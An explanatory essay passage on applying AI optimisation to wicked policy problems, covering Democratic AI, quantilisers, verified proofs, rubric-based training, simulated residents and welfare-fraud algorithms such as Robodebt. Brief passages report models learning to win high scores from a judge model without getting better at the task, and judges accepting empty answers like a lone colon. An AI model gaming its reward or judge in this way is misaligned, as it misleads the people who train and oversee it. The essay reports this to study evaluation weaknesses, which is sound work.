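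These studies don't show how much of the rise in segregation the algorithm caused. The parents in the interviews were also unusually well educated, and the researchers acknowledge that they heard too little from low-income, Black and Hispanic families. Still, the enrolment figures show that a system can satisfy people's stated preferences but fail to serve the purpose of asking for them.

Computers helped the district more when it used them for a smaller task. According to Robertson and Salehi, in 2014 a doctoral student showed officials simulations of a proposal to rank local children above those from underserved neighbourhoods. The simulations suggested that the change would hinder fair access, and the officials rejected it.

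### A rule trained to win votes

Another approach is to let people judge the results and train the machine to win their approval. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried this with an investment game. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and three others each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the version. Everyone chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%. A rule then divided the fund among the players.

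The team trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. A reinforcement learner then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players, and new groups of people tested it against three rivals. Each group played under the learned rule and one rival, then voted on which to use again for money. The table shows what each rival would pay if the rich player put in 5 of 10 coins and the others each put in all 2 of theirs, creating a fund that grows to 17.6 coins.

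| Rival rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Rich player gets | Each other player gets | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of what they had. The team trained people for about an hour and paid them for each vote they won, but the AI still won 62.4% of the vote against them. A version trained on perfectly self-interested virtual players did worse with real people. When players had unequal numbers of coins, it gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, so the rich player stopped contributing and everyone ended up worse off.

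Koster and colleagues did not have to decide how much equality was worth, as the designers of the simulated taxes did. They found a rule that players preferred to some well-known alternatives, which is a substantial result. But they had already decided that a majority should settle the matter and that only the four players could vote. For a freeway, people would dispute whether suburban commuters should vote on a road through someone else's neighbourhood. There may also be no majority winner, since each of the three routes loses to one of the others by two to one.

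The players could also try each rule for ten rounds before they voted, but a city can't build two freeways to see which one people prefer. Nothing in the game affected anyone outside it. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They suggest adding protections to the objective, much as laws protect minorities, but somebody would have to choose those protections. The team describes the method as a way to research policies, "not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere".

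### Serving people who disagree

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to design AI systems for people whose values differ, without first merging those values into one. Developers can easily merge them by accident, because they commonly train language models on pooled ratings from many people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the usual way of pooling these ratings is equivalent to the Borda count, a points system that breaks one of Arrow's conditions. When ratings are pooled, a majority can also outvote the people who know most about a harm. If most raters don't notice a form of discrimination, the model learns that the discrimination is acceptable.

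A system can represent disagreement in several ways. It can set out the range of reasonable answers, adopt whichever viewpoint its user asks for, or give different answers in proportion to how many people hold them. For the freeway, the first would present all three routes, the second would recommend A to a commuter and C to a park user, and the third would recommend each route a third of the time. All three represent the city's views more accurately than a single score does, but only the third picks a route for the whole city, and it does so by lottery.

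Benavoli and colleagues apply a similar idea to the off-switch problem. They allow a person to have several utility functions, which makes some options incomparable. In one version, the person chooses the Pareto frontier of a set of options, and the machine has to infer the criteria from such choices. The frontier includes all three freeway routes, because each is the best on at least one criterion.

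Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a larger change, in which people agree on standards for each role that an AI system fills and align the system with those standards rather than with anyone's preferences. A good assistant, for example, would admit what it doesn't know about a person's values, help them understand a hard choice without claiming to know which option is best, and refuse to harm others on their behalf.

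For wicked problems, seeking agreement on how a system should behave seems more promising than looking for one shared objective. Commuters and householders who will never agree on a route might agree that a planning system must show who loses under each route and must not hide any options. Even that could be contentious, since some residents would insist that the options include building nothing. A system that met this standard would also leave the choice of route to the city.

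### Stopping short of the maximum

Some researchers accept that any measure, learned or written, will be partly wrong, and try to limit the damage by optimising less. The simplest way is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. A satisficing system takes the first option it finds that scores above a threshold. With equal weights and a threshold of 5.5, it would reject freeway route A and accept whichever of B or C it examined first. It has less reason to seek out extreme plans, but the first plan above the threshold could still be terrible in some way the score leaves out.

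A quantiliser does come with a guarantee. Jessica Taylor designed the quantiliser at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem using a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, instead of taking the highest-scoring action.

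Suppose a city has 1,000 plans of the kind its planners usually propose, all equally likely, and sets *q* to 0.1. The quantiliser picks from the top 100, so no plan's chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 100. If one plan would cause a disaster that the score doesn't detect, the city has at most a 1% chance of getting it. A maximiser would choose that plan for certain if it had the highest score. More generally, for any kind of harm:

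expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from an ordinary plan

Nobody has to list the possible harms in advance, which is a clear advantage over trying to write a complete measure. However, the guarantee is only useful against harms that are rare among ordinary plans. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 plans run the road through a poor neighbourhood because land there is cheap. If the score rewards low cost, all of the top 100 plans could be among those 200. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because ten times a 20% chance exceeds 100%. A system that starts with the city's usual plans would give little protection to residents who object to how the city has always planned its roads.

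The city also needs enough ordinary plans to choose from, and it may have very few for an unusual problem. A language model could write a thousand more, but picking at random among them would add little variety if they are as alike as the proposals Peter and colleagues collected on homelessness.

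## Testing a plan, learning from it and knowing when to stop

Once a city has a measure of success, whether officials wrote it or a machine learned it from residents, somebody still has to find out how well each plan scores. Optimising systems mostly do this by trial and error. A program that learns chess by playing against itself can finish a game in seconds, record the result, reset the board and play again, millions of times. It needs that many trials because any single win may be luck, and it needs the score soon after the moves to work out which ones led to it. It also needs the reset, so that a terrible game wastes only a few seconds of computing.

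A freeway offers none of this. It is a one-shot operation, as Rittel and Webber pointed out, and its effects appear over thirty years, mixed with those of everything else that happens in the neighbourhood. Planners have substitutes for trial and error, and AI has made several of them cheaper. How much each one helps depends on what it tests.

### Where a computer can check the answer

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers covered 372 of about 4,000 open problems the company had posed, and completely solved about 63% of those 372. The model therefore failed to completely solve roughly 94% of the problems it tried. These failures hardly mattered, because the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro (OpenAI, *Sharing AI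 progress in mathematics*) and a failed attempt at a theorem leaves the theorem unchanged. A housing ministry could not try 4,000 policies and keep only those that worked, because the failed policies would also affect people's housing.

Somebody has to separate the good attempts from the bad, and in mathematics a computer can increasingly do it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*,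 notes that there was no paper, only Lean code. The code ran to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read. But Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

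The Riemann hypothesis was hard, but it was a tame problem throughout the 167 years it stayed open. AI has advanced fastest on problems like this partly because the same check people use to accept a final solution can also score a machine's attempts along the way.

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the statement proved is the one intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a few lines of code that look like Fermat's last theorem. They state that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3. In Lean those numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. But a different slip could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would accept a proof of that. Of the 290 OpenAI results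 that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

This was easy to settle for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted the statement in Lean's shared library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved that statement. It can be much harder for other theorems. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

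So people still have to do a small amount of formulation even when a problem is tame. Mathematicians can finish it because they agree about what the theorem means. But a tenants' union and a landlords' association could both read every line of a formal statement of "homelessness" and still reject it.

### Training with a checker and without one

Developers use the same kind of check to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program scores each attempt 1 if the answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scales these differences and uses them to adjust the model, making it more likely to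 write what it wrote in the right attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the wrong ones. If all eight attempts are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The method works very well where it applies. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the share of problems one of its models solved on a single try in an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to judge the answers, because a model in training may learn to get high scores from such a judge without getting better at the task.

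Nobody can write a program that marks a plan to reduce homelessness right or wrong. For open-ended tasks, developers usually use another language model as the judge, often with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training this way improved a model's results on a set of medical questions by up to about 30%, compared with asking the judge for a single overall mark. The improvement was also measured with a rubric, which doctors had written. That is reasonable in medicine because doctors largely agree, for example, that a good answer about chest pain tells the patient when to call an ambulance.

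Judges can also accept empty answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave language models the correct answer to a question and asked whether a response matched it. The models often accepted a single colon, or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. After the team retrained a judge on empty answers, it rarely accepted them, so this fault looks fixable. Even Lean has had the kind of bug that could let a false proof through, and the people who checked the Riemann proof ran several independently written checkers on it.

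A better judge would not help choose the criteria. A rubric for housing plans might give three points for preventing evictions and one for building quickly, and a landlords' association would want the reverse. The rubric is a weighted sum, as in the freeway example, with a language model filling in the scores. A model trained on it will get better at writing plans that the rubric's authors like.

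### Forecasts

If a city can't test its plans, it might at least predict their effects. AI systems have become very good at forecasting. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 in spring 2025.

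Forecasting has the feedback that planning lacks. Under one simple scoring rule, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of 80% gets a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A system can collect thousands of such scores in a few months. But somebody has to write each question so that it has a clear answer by a fixed date. "Will the official count of people sleeping outside fall by 10% before January 2028?" is a good question for a forecasting contest, but the count is only a proxy for homelessness and leaves out parts of the problem.

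A city comparing three freeway routes needs a conditional forecast for each, but it will build only one, so nobody can score the other two forecasts. The forecast for the route it does build may also mislead. If the city would choose the expensive route only in a boom, a forecaster could correctly predict that incomes will be higher if that route is built, even if the road does nothing for incomes. Forecasters can try to allow for this, but the contest results don't show how well they do it, because contests mostly reward predicting what will happen rather than what a choice would cause.

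Suppose all of that went well, and a system correctly forecast that route A would save each commuter nine minutes a day and that 300 families would lose their homes. This would greatly improve the optimiser's model, *P*(*y* | *x*), but contribute nothing to the measure, *u*(*y*). Commuters and householders could agree on what the road would do and still disagree about whether to build it.

### Simulated residents

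A simulation makes many trials and resets possible again. Language models simulate the people a policy would affect, as they did in some of the tax experiments, and a planner can run the same year a hundred times under different rules. The value of the exercise depends on how closely the simulated people resemble the real ones.

Simulated people can answer surveys much as real people do. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model use the transcripts to answer a standard social survey in each person's place. The model's answers matched people's real answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. But a planner seldom has a two-hour interview with each resident, and wants to know what people will do under a policy they have never lived with.

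Tests of that are less encouraging. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, reviewed simulations in social, economic, policy and psychological research and found significant discrepancies from real human behaviour, which they blamed partly on the models and partly on how researchers had set up the simulations. Models have improved a lot since then, but Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, say researchers still rarely check such simulations against documented outcomes. They built a test from 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses, gave the models only evidence that predated each decision, and asked whether the policy would pass, whom it would affect and whether it would help or harm them. Several interacting agents that divided the work did worse than a single model given everything. When simulated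 actors changed course, they did so because the discussion had shown them new options, not because anyone had persuaded them. Planners should therefore be slow to treat a lifelike debate between a simulated union and a simulated landlord as a forecast.

A simulation can also match the average response while getting individual people's responses wrong. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) modelled how Dutch social-housing tenants would respond to energy renovations, using personas drawn from earlier surveys of the hassle, uncertainty and gain that tenants expected. A small open model trained with GRPO produced the best overall results, so the method that drives progress in mathematics can help here too if there are real answers to train on. The paper recommends judging such simulations by the spread of responses and by individual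 questions as well as by averages. If support averages 3 out of 5, every tenant may be lukewarm, or half may be delighted and half furious, and the landlord would need to plan differently for each case.

Two studies from 2025 tested language models on homelessness. *Street-Level AI* (2025) used real records of people who needed homeless services and had models prioritise them. The rankings changed from one run to the next, differed between models, and departed from the vulnerability scores agencies already use. But when models compared cases two at a time, their choices broadly resembled those of ordinary people. In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how models choose policies. They wrote scenarios for South Bend, Barcelona, Johannesburg and Macau, compared the models' choices with those of experts on homelessness, and tested recommended policies on a simulated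 population. They considered the results promising, provided that local experts calibrate the system.

Neither study could test whether fewer people ended up on the street. Agreement with experts is a sensible check on competence, but experts on homelessness disagree with each other. The policy options in the second study also came from a particular theory of human development, in which the measure of a society is what its members are able to do and be. Someone who judges housing policy by its cost to taxpayers would have drawn up different options.

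A simulation's errors become more serious when an optimiser uses it. A planner who tests five policies on simulated residents will probably encounter a few of the model's errors. An optimiser that tests five million policies and selects the one with the highest score may choose a policy that scores well only because the simulated residents behave unrealistically.

Simulations may be more useful for rehearsal. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes work on evacuation plans for a university graduation attended by thousands of people. Simple physical models of a crowd left out communication, coordination and trust, which proved critical to the plans. As the simulation improved, the officials' expectations and priorities changed, and the developers had to change what it simulated. This is a good way to learn about a problem, but a simulation that keeps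 changing is not a fixed test that a plan can pass.

### Field experiments

Experiments on real people avoid the question of realism. Researchers choose at random who gets a policy and who doesn't, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the policy must be the cause. Arrhenius and Roussos are right to trust such experiments on many questions of cause and effect.

Homelessness provides a good example. Housing First programmes give homeless people with mental illness a home straight away, without asking them to stop drinking or accept treatment first. *National At Home/Chez Soi Final Report* (Goering, Veldhuizen and colleagues, 2014) describes a randomised trial with around 2,000 people in five Canadian cities. In the last six months of the study, 62% of those in the programme were housed the whole time, compared with 31% of those who got the usual services. People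 had argued for years about whether such tenants would keep their homes, and a result like this should change the mind of anyone who doubted they would.

But both groups improved by similar amounts in their mental health symptoms and their problems with drugs and alcohol. The trial was a clear success to someone who thinks the aim is to get people housed, but someone who thinks the aim is recovery from addiction could call it a disappointment. The trial measured both outcomes carefully, and a larger sample would not settle which of them matters more.

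Experiments can also miss what happens at full scale. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, studied a scheme that gave schools extra teachers on short contracts. The researchers assigned two versions of the scheme at random, and pupils' test scores rose where a charity ran it but not where the government did. A small trial also has little effect on the market around it. Housing vouchers for 500 families will hardly affect a city's rents, but vouchers for 50,000 might raise them for everyone else.

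Delay is harder to deal with, because some effects on children can't be measured until they grow up. Between 1994 and 1998, a US programme called Moving to Opportunity used a lottery to give poor families vouchers to move to better-off neighbourhoods. For years, the adults who won earned no more than those who lost. Then *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) found that children who had moved before they were 13 earned 31% more in their mid-twenties. Older children who moved gained nothing, and may have lost a little.

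Software can now both run and analyse an experiment, sending more and more participants to whichever version is doing best. This works well for testing the wording of a payment reminder, because it is clear within a month who has paid. If such a system had run the voucher lottery with adults' earnings after five years as the measure of success, the results would not have justified offering more vouchers.

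### The boundary of the test

Every test needs a boundary, because nobody can measure all the effects of anything. Pérez-Ortiz uses self-driving cars to show what can go wrong. Their software drives smoothly and picks efficient routes, which cuts emissions from driving by about 21% per vehicle. But if people can read or sleep on the way to work, they may travel more, and estimates of the increase in a household's mileage range from 2% to 47%. Over their lifetimes, self-driving electric cars may cause about 8% more emissions than electric cars that people drive themselves.

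The first and last of these figures come from *Rebound effects undermine carbon footprint reduction potential of autonomous electric vehicles* (Onat, Mandouri and colleagues, 2023), a study of twelve car models in Qatar. The saving in driving emissions is 21.2% in the abstract but 17% in the detailed results. The table shows the detailed results for cars that run on electricity from natural gas, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per car.

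| Stage | Ordinary electric car | Self-driving electric car | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 22.18 | 18.47 | −17% |
| Manufacturing | 15.71 | 21.96 | +40% |
| Recycling | −6.47 | −6.63 | Slightly larger saving |
| Whole life | 31.42 | 33.80 | +8% |

Manufacturing emissions rise because the car needs sensors and computers, and wears out sooner if it travels further each year. Onat and colleagues estimated the extra travel by asking 330 drivers how much more they would use such a car. This is a weak basis for a forecast, since hardly any of them can have owned one. The result also varies with where the car is made, and whole-life emissions fell for cars made in France or the United States.

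The mileage figure comes from a different paper, Taiebat, Stolper and Xu's *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use* (2019), which used a survey of American travel to estimate how households respond to the cost of driving, including the cost of their time. It found that a 10% fall in the cost of fuel leads to about 1% more driving, and a 10% fall in the cost of time to about 4% more. By its estimates, a 38% fall in the cost of time would cancel the energy saved by a 20% gain in fuel efficiency. The three figures therefore shouldn't be added together. The 8% already includes extra travel and wasn't calculated by adding 2% or 47% to another figure.

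Other boundaries give much more favourable estimates. *Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Massar et al., 2021) cites an estimate that a shared electric robotaxi in 2030 would emit 87% to 94% less per mile than a petrol car did in 2014. That comparison attributes the benefits of the electric motor to the software. It also measures emissions per mile, so it does not show whether people travel more miles.

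An engineer could widen the measure to cover factories and total mileage, and an optimiser would then search for cars that do well on it. But somebody has to decide how to count the extra journeys. Some will be longer commutes from distant suburbs. Others will be trips by elderly and disabled people who could not drive before, and for them the extra travel is the purpose of the car.

### When to stop looking

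An optimiser has a perfectly good rule for when to stop searching: stop when the expected gain from looking further falls below the cost of looking. Suppose each new plan costs *c* to find and evaluate, its score *X* is uncertain, and the best plan so far scores *s*. The search should go on only while

E[max(*X* − *s*, 0)] > *c*

The left side is the average improvement from one more plan, counting a worse plan as no improvement because the city can ignore it. If scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, the left side equals (10 − *s*)²/20. At a cost of 0.2 points per plan, the search should stop once it finds a plan that scores at least 8. If better software cuts the cost to 0.05, the search should continue until it finds one that scores at least 9. The rule calculates this threshold, which someone would have to choose for a satisficing system.

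It needs an estimate of how good the undiscovered plans are, which is a guess if nobody can list the options. It also needs a measure of success to compare the expected gain from more study with its cost. Take the three freeway routes, and suppose that another year of study has a one in five chance of finding a fourth route, D, that scores 8 for travel time, 7 for homes kept and 4 for parkland. On the commuters' weights, D would score 6.75, half a point more than their favourite existing route, so the expected gain from the study is 0.1. On the householders' weights, D would be a quarter of a point better, so the expected gain is 0.05. Park users would still prefer route C, so their expected gain is zero. If the year of study costs the equivalent of 0.08 points, it is worth doing on the commuters' measure but not on the other two. The groups can reach these different conclusions while agreeing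 about the odds, the cost and every score in the table, because they weight the scores differently.

They would also disagree about the downsides of further study. The engineers' salaries are in dollars, so someone has to decide how many dollars a point is worth. The delay is usually the larger downside, and it affects people unequally. Each further month of study keeps the commuters in traffic jams, but it also lets the householders stay in their homes, and they would be glad for the study to go on indefinitely.

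## Authority and responsibility for the decision

Someone eventually has to end the study and choose which of the three freeway routes to build. Under Rittel and Webber's tenth property of wicked problems, that person has "no right to be wrong", meaning that they are responsible for the consequences of the choice.

People may object to letting a machine choose a road's route because they think it cannot find the right answer, has no authority to impose one, or leaves nobody accountable for its errors. A more accurate machine would address only the first objection. An engineer who correctly concludes that route C is best still has no right to order its construction, while an elected council has that right even if it picks the wrong route. If every councillor has retired by the time the road opens, residents may find nobody to hold to account for a decision the council was entitled to make.

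### Politics in a threshold

Hatipoğlu, in *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles*, argues that algorithms relocate the politics in such decisions rather than remove it. His main example is the detection of welfare fraud. A government wants to protect public money, but it also wants people in need to claim what they are due without fear, and it should not treat all poor people as suspects. No dataset contains a ranking of these aims. Before a fraud-detection model can run, someone must decide what counts as suspicious, which facts about a claimant matter, and how high a score must be for an official to check the claim. Whoever makes those choices has ranked the aims, but the claimant sees only a flag or a score.

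A little arithmetic shows how much a threshold can contain. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability *p* of being wrong. Finding a wrong claim is worth *G*, and putting an honest claimant through a needless review does harm *H*. A review is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H*/(*G* + *H*).

If *G* is £300 and *H* is £100, officials should check every claim with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. If they instead value the worry and lost time of a review at £600, the threshold rises to about 67% and far fewer people get a letter, even if the model and its probabilities stay the same.

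### The housing-benefit flags

The British government has published the rules of one such system in unusual detail. Housing benefit helps tenants on low incomes pay their rent, and local councils administer it. *Appendix A* (2021), a set of answers from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to councils' questions, describes a model that estimates how likely each claim is to end or shrink. The model uses facts such as the claimant's age, gender, savings, type of tenancy and number of dependants. The DWP then marks the 400,000 highest-scoring claims in the country as priorities for a full review.

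That threshold is set as a number of claims rather than a level of risk, so the system would still mark 400,000 claims as high-risk even if every tenant in Britain gave accurate information.

The model also counts only reductions in benefit. DWP says it leaves out increases because undetected reductions are much larger in total, and combining the two would make the measure less meaningful. It expects reviews to find both, but a year of underpayment does not move a tenant up the list. If a claimant fails to answer the council's questions and the council stops the benefit, it may count the review as a success, so the record does not distinguish someone who was cheating from someone who could not cope with the form.

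Each of these rules is a political choice about how the state should treat its tenants, not a computing error, so Hatipoğlu describes the scheme well. He also thinks algorithms make political choices harder to see, but that is less clear here. DWP had to write its choices down, and anyone can read them. A benefits officer who had always checked young men more closely would have left no such document. Moving political choices into an algorithm may therefore make them easier to find, at least for people who know to look.

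The scheme has also made prediction errors. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports figures that the campaign group obtained from DWP. In the pilot, two thirds of the high-risk claims that councils reviewed were for the wrong amount. After three years of real use, only one third were. The group says about £4.4 million was spent on checking the other two thirds, who were receiving the right amount. Its headline gives 200,000 as the number of people flagged by mistake, whereas Hatipoğlu gives it as the total number of claims flagged. If the headline is right, councils reviewed about 300,000 claims.

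It is harder to say whether one in three is a bad rate. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes a separate programme in which thousands of staff reviewed claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. They found 20% of the claims incorrect in 2024–25, below the 24% in a random sample, though the sample counted errors as small as 10p. The comparison with housing benefit is rough, and a fair test of the housing model would need a random sample of housing-benefit claims. By the formula above, reviews with a one-in-three success rate are worthwhile if finding a wrong claim is worth more than twice the harm of a needless review. The Department for Work and Pensions evidently thinks the scheme is worth running, since its bulletin *LA Welfare Direct 12/2025* (2025) prepares councils for the scheme's seventh year.

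A newer DWP model flags requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, and a caseworker reviews those it rates as high-risk. According to the National Audit Office, DWP found the model about three times better at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. The model also referred too many claimants aged 45 and over and too many who were not UK nationals. Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law that DWP had enough data to check. DWP concluded that continuing to use the model was reasonable and proportionate.

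Engineers might be able to fix the excess referrals. Whether a threefold improvement justifies them in the meantime is a value judgement, and DWP, the department that runs the model, made it. But DWP did have to answer questions about that judgement. It published the fairness results in July 2025, after a parliamentary committee had repeatedly raised concerns, and the national auditor examined them three months later. The auditor's study was also limited in scope, covering overpayments but not underpayments.

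### Robodebt and SyRI

The errors were much worse in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their average income and demanded repayment based on the difference. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she truthfully reported nothing, and therefore to owe money.

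Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, an average of at most about A$4,300 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A royal commission reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the law's rules on calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The commissioner's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls averaging income without other evidence "patently unreliable".

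One can condemn Robodebt without a theory of wicked problems, because even someone who cared only about public money would want the government to claim the right debts. Robodebt is also weak evidence that optimisers fail on wicked problems, because it did not search for anything and so was not an optimising system. MacQuillan's *Public policymaking* cites it as a scandal that officials could have prevented by listening to the people affected, which seems right. The paper also makes the common complaint that AI's opacity removes any route to due process, but this fits Robodebt badly because its central calculation was a division that anyone could check.

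The scheme did involve one real choice about values, namely whether the recipient or the department should find the evidence when their records differed. The government would have had to make that choice even if the arithmetic had been right. Hatipoğlu points out that the scheme transferred the work, the burden of proof and the risk to welfare recipients, some of whom could barely use the online system.

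Using a computer did not hide who was responsible, but the government acted late. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the rival party's government, accuses ministers of dismissing or ignoring warnings for almost five years and puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The rival party had an obvious political interest in the matter, but tribunals had been ruling against averaging while the scheme ran.

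The Dutch system SyRI raises the question of values with less outright error involved. It combined data from several public bodies to identify people more likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. According to Hatipoğlu, a Dutch court halted its use in 2020 on human rights grounds. More accurate predictions would not necessarily have resolved that kind of objection. Even a system that identified only real fraudsters would have had to search the records of many people who had done nothing wrong. How much of this searching a society should tolerate is a question about privacy and public money, and the judges had the authority to rule on it.

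### When human review comes too late

Governments often answer such worries by promising that a person will review whatever the algorithm recommends. Hatipoğlu thinks this review may come too late if the algorithm has already structured the options, defined the categories and shifted the burden of proof.

The freeway example shows how this can happen to a conscientious reviewer. Suppose the city's optimiser scores routes on travel time and homes, weighted equally, because nobody gave it a measure of parkland. Route B scores 7, A scores 5.5 and C scores 4. The software sends only the top two to an official who cares a great deal about parks. She looks up their parkland scores, finds that A has 5 and B has 3, and chooses A. She has exercised independent judgement, but A destroys the most homes. She never saw route C, which scores 9 for parkland and 5 for homes and would have suited her better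 than A on both counts.

The more plans the software searches, the less control an official has over the decision. She can study three routes in an afternoon, but if the software has examined five million plans and shows her ten, she has no practical way to find out what it rejected. The ten may also be nearly identical, so her choice among them would decide very little.

When a model selects welfare claims for review, the council officer sees only the claims it flags. The officer can clear a tenant who was wrongly flagged, but does not see an underpaid tenant whom the model had no reason to flag. A flagged tenant may also have had to produce evidence before the officer looks at the claim.

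Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals struck down income averaging in numerous decisions, yet the Robodebt scheme remained in place until 2019. An appeal comes after the decision and can cancel one person's debt while the department keeps applying the same rule to everyone else, so the people least able to appeal get the least protection.

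IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission's finding that removing the human element from Robodebt was "a key factor in the harm it did". A caseworker who asked to see payslips would surely have caught many of the false debts. But a caseworker instructed to accept averaged income would have approved them, so reviewers also need the power to question the rule. The commission recommended a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could look for faults across thousands of cases.

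Some of the other remedies take few resources. An agency can review a random sample of the claims that its model did not flag, to see whom the model misses. A city can have its council approve the criteria before the search starts, and have the software find the best plan on each criterion as well as the best overall. In the example, this would have shown the official route C, provided someone had listed parkland as a criterion. These measures help only if the council can still change the criteria after residents have seen the results.

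### Decisions that no one person makes

Perhaps this is too much to expect of any one decision-maker. Levine (2026), in *Will AI Solve Our Wicked Problems?*, points out that societies already rely on institutions to answer wicked questions without any one person deciding. A labour market combines huge numbers of separate choices and produces wages. Law and medicine turn more information and decisions than anyone could follow into rulings and advice. These institutions can feel impersonal or even cruel, but they consist of human inputs, rules and some hardware. Levine thinks a language model is much the same, because people wrote the text it learned from, designed the software and built the data centres.

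Levine asked ChatGPT and Claude whether AI could resolve wicked problems. ChatGPT replied that AI cannot choose values "in a legitimate way", and both implied that they lacked the standing to do so. Levine does not think this settles the matter, because if models refuse to answer such questions, their developers have chosen to make them refuse. He thinks AI can address complexity, uncertainty and disagreement about values, as the older institutions do.

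This is a good reply to the view that an answer has authority only if some individual thought it through. Nobody thought through the general level of wages. But people put up with these institutions partly because they can do something about the results. A litigant can appeal, a worker can turn down a job, and a parliament can pass a minimum wage. A planning system could have similar safeguards, but a city would have to create them, because training a model on a great deal of human text does not supply any.

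The institutions also weight people differently. An election gives each voter one vote, and a market gives more weight to people with more money. A language model's training gives more weight to people who have written more, though its developers then adjust the result. A commuter who has posted about traffic for fifteen years may have influenced the model more than a street of householders. Elections and markets have critics too, but it is hard to see why people who have written more should have more influence over the city's choice of freeway.

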